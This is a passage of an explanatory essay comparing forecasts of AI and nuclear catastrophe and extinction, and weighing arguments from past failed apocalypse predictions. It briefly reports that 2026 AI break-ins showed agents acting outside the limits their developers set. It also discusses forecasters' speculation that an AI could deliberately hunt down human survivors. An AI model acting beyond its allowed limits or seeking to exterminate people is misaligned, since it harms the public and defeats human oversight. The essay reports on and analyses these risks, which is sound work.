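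Forecasters do expect AI disasters to spread through the systems that people depend on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that ended in June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Respondents estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among AI experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

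The public's median was only 35%. Yet most Americans had told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, an outcome far worse than an accident that kills 50 people. The two surveys are only roughly comparable, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that everyone who chose "likely" expected extinction. It also suggests that many people seldom think about AI disasters that are worse than a fake video but less severe than human extinction.

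Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack also blame all-or-nothing thinking for some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race, and fear that it will do the same with AI. If a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will win everything, it has a reason to hurry and skip safety tests. Hatz describes a mathematical model of such races, by Stafford and colleagues, in which the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. In that model, safety research can even raise the risk, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

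Nuclear winter offered an argument against racing. Sagan reasoned that a country could destroy its enemy, suffer little retaliation and still ruin its own harvests, an idea that later researchers called "self-assured destruction". Similarly, a country could win the race to superintelligence and then lose control of the system it had built. But this argument works only if losing control would be catastrophic, so it supports the warnings of extinction more than it supports Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's emphasis on present harms.

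### The apocalypses that never came

Some critics argue that people have predicted the end of civilisation many times and have always been wrong, without examining AI at all. Ben Landau-Taylor gives the most detailed version of this argument in his April 2026 essay for Palladium. The table summarises the history he presents.

| Feared cause | Period | What happened, in his account |
|---|---|---|
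| War with ever more powerful weapons | 1918–1939 | War came and killed about 7% of Europe's population, but civilisation survived |
| Worldwide radiation from "cobalt bombs" | From 1950 | Nobody built one, and fallout spreads too unevenly to cover the earth |
| Overpopulation | From 1968 | Food became more abundant |
| Pollution and exhausted resources | From 1972 | Industry became cleaner and found more resources |
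| Nuclear winter | 1980s | The models did badly in tests, and the Cold War ended |
| Global warming | From the late 1980s | The sea did not drown coastal cities on schedule |

Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme. Some then vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two, with looser arguments but careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these descriptions without the caveats. People wait twenty or thirty years and gradually lose interest. He believes fear of AI is now following this path.

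He does not conclude that AI is safe. He writes that each prediction needs judging on its merits and that technology may well destroy civilisation one day. He advises demanding a complete argument, because the public is drawn to incomplete ones. That is sensible, but it applies equally to arguments that AI is harmless, even those that look complete.

Lewis does draw the stronger conclusion. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics, all of which proved wrong, and says the only question is why people make such claims. His conclusion depends on three premises, all of which have problems: that the earlier predictions were wrong, that they are a fair sample of past warnings, and that the AI prediction shares whatever made them wrong.

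Some of the predictions were partly right. The interwar pessimists correctly expected another great war with more destructive weapons, and some foresaw the bombing of cities. Lewis mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Covid arrived soon afterwards and killed 7 million by Lewis's count, so the pundit had exaggerated a real danger.

Other dangers shrank because people acted on the warnings. Landau-Taylor credits "the normal operation of industry" with ending the pollution crisis, but he also says that most wealthy countries made cleaner technology compulsory in the 1970s. Lewis himself says that dismantling nuclear arsenals reduced the risk of catastrophe. A warning was not a false alarm if people prevented the disaster by acting on it. Campaigners can misuse this reply, since they can always claim that the disaster would have happened without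 their campaign. But it is convincing for pollution, because the laws and the scrubbers are on record.

Nobody would be alive to record a prediction of extinction that came true, so survivors will always find that every past prediction of extinction was wrong, however dangerous their history was. Suppose humanity had faced five separate dangers, each with a 20% chance of killing everyone. It would have had about a one-in-three chance of surviving them all. If each danger had carried only a 1% chance, it would have had a 95% chance of surviving. Even if one ignores the fact that only survivors can look back, survival is rather weak evidence of safety, because it is only about three times as likely in the safe history as in the very dangerous one.

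But this reply covers only extinction. Plenty of people would have lived to describe the famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s, but famine in that decade was far more limited than he expected. The missing-observer problem also gives no reason to think that past dangers were large.

Near misses can provide such a reason. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, which they counted as never having happened in 77 years. Some used the "rule of three", under which something that has not happened in 77 years probably has a yearly chance below 3 in 77, or about 4%. That limit is not very reassuring, since a 4% chance each year would mean about a one-in-three chance over the next decade.

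Others therefore counted the times when war nearly broke out, such as the Cuban missile crisis. If there were ten such incidents, and each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this method has weaknesses, because forecasters must decide which incidents count and how dangerous each was, and governments may have kept some of them secret.

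The AI break-ins of 2026 are evidence for one step in the argument, that AI agents can act outside the limits their developers set. They were not near misses in this sense, because they did not bring humanity close to extinction.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes the choice of examples. For every false alarm, he says, one can name a danger that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco, leaded petrol or the painkiller OxyContin. A critic who wants to use past false alarms against a new warning would first have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. Landau-Taylor's list can't show this because it covers only fears that became popular.

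Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Szilard worked out how to produce one. It was already well known that eminent experts can be wrong about what is possible, so this example adds almost nothing to the case that superintelligence is possible.

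The argument from failed predictions is useful only as a warning against treating widespread fear as evidence of danger. The claim that people lose interest after twenty or thirty years does not fit nuclear war very well. Eighty years after Hiroshima, nearly half of Americans still told YouGov that the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years.

### How forecasters compare the two dangers

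The 2022 tournament is the best available attempt to estimate both risks. Over four months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The table shows the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Median chance | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger |
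|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The order depends on the outcome and the period. Both groups thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2030. By 2100 the superforecasters still put nuclear catastrophe first, but the experts put AI first. For extinction by 2100, both groups rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war. (The institute rounds the superforecasters' ratio up to "roughly an order of magnitude".)

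The forecasters evidently thought that an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a nuclear one to cause human extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' median risk of extinction by their median risk of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Some forecasters doubted that an AI would do so, given the resources needed to reach millions of people in remote places.

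The public ranks the two risks in the opposite order. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, far more Americans named nuclear war than AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The college graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, however, gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that each would cause extinction by 2100. People who choose nuclear war may be thinking of how many people it would kill, and probably few of them have considered how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand.

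The experts' forecasts should be treated with caution. Only 13 nuclear experts and about 30 AI experts gave them, and the expert columns for AI and nuclear war come from different people. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which extinction by AI is a prominent concern. Asking for odds instead of percentages also greatly lowered the public's estimates, and nobody has tested how much it would lower the forecasters'.

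Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much through discussion, despite payments for persuasive arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because nobody would be able to check forecasts for 2100 for a long time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked some of the short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all the subjects the institute could check, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long term than inaccurate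 ones.

The mistake about AI progress still matters because the superforecasters' low estimates partly depended on it. In a follow-up survey, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if developers built human-level AI by 2070, more than four times their estimate for extinction by AI without that condition. The same condition raised the experts' estimate from 2% to 6%. The higher figures are probably the better starting point for someone who now expects such systems much sooner than the forecasters did in 2022.

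The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey supports the same conclusion. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI, leaving about a third for nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, so nuclear war could still have ranked first. The institute gave no separate figure for nuclear war, and the categories overlap because an AI system might help to start a nuclear war.

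People can have reasons besides probability for spending more on one danger than another. When the institute asked the 2022 forecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000, both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as an AI one. They may have believed governments were already spending much more on nuclear risks.

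Yann LeCun's remark that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" may be compatible with these forecasts, though it seems to contradict them. If "doom" means extinction and a nuclear holocaust is a war that many people survive, he was comparing AI extinction with nuclear catastrophe. The superforecasters of 2022 put these at 0.38% and 4% by 2100, so they could have agreed with him. The experts' figures were 3% and 8%, which would support "less likely" but perhaps not "a lot less likely". If "doom" also includes AI catastrophes with survivors, the experts disagreed with LeCun, because they thought such a catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one.
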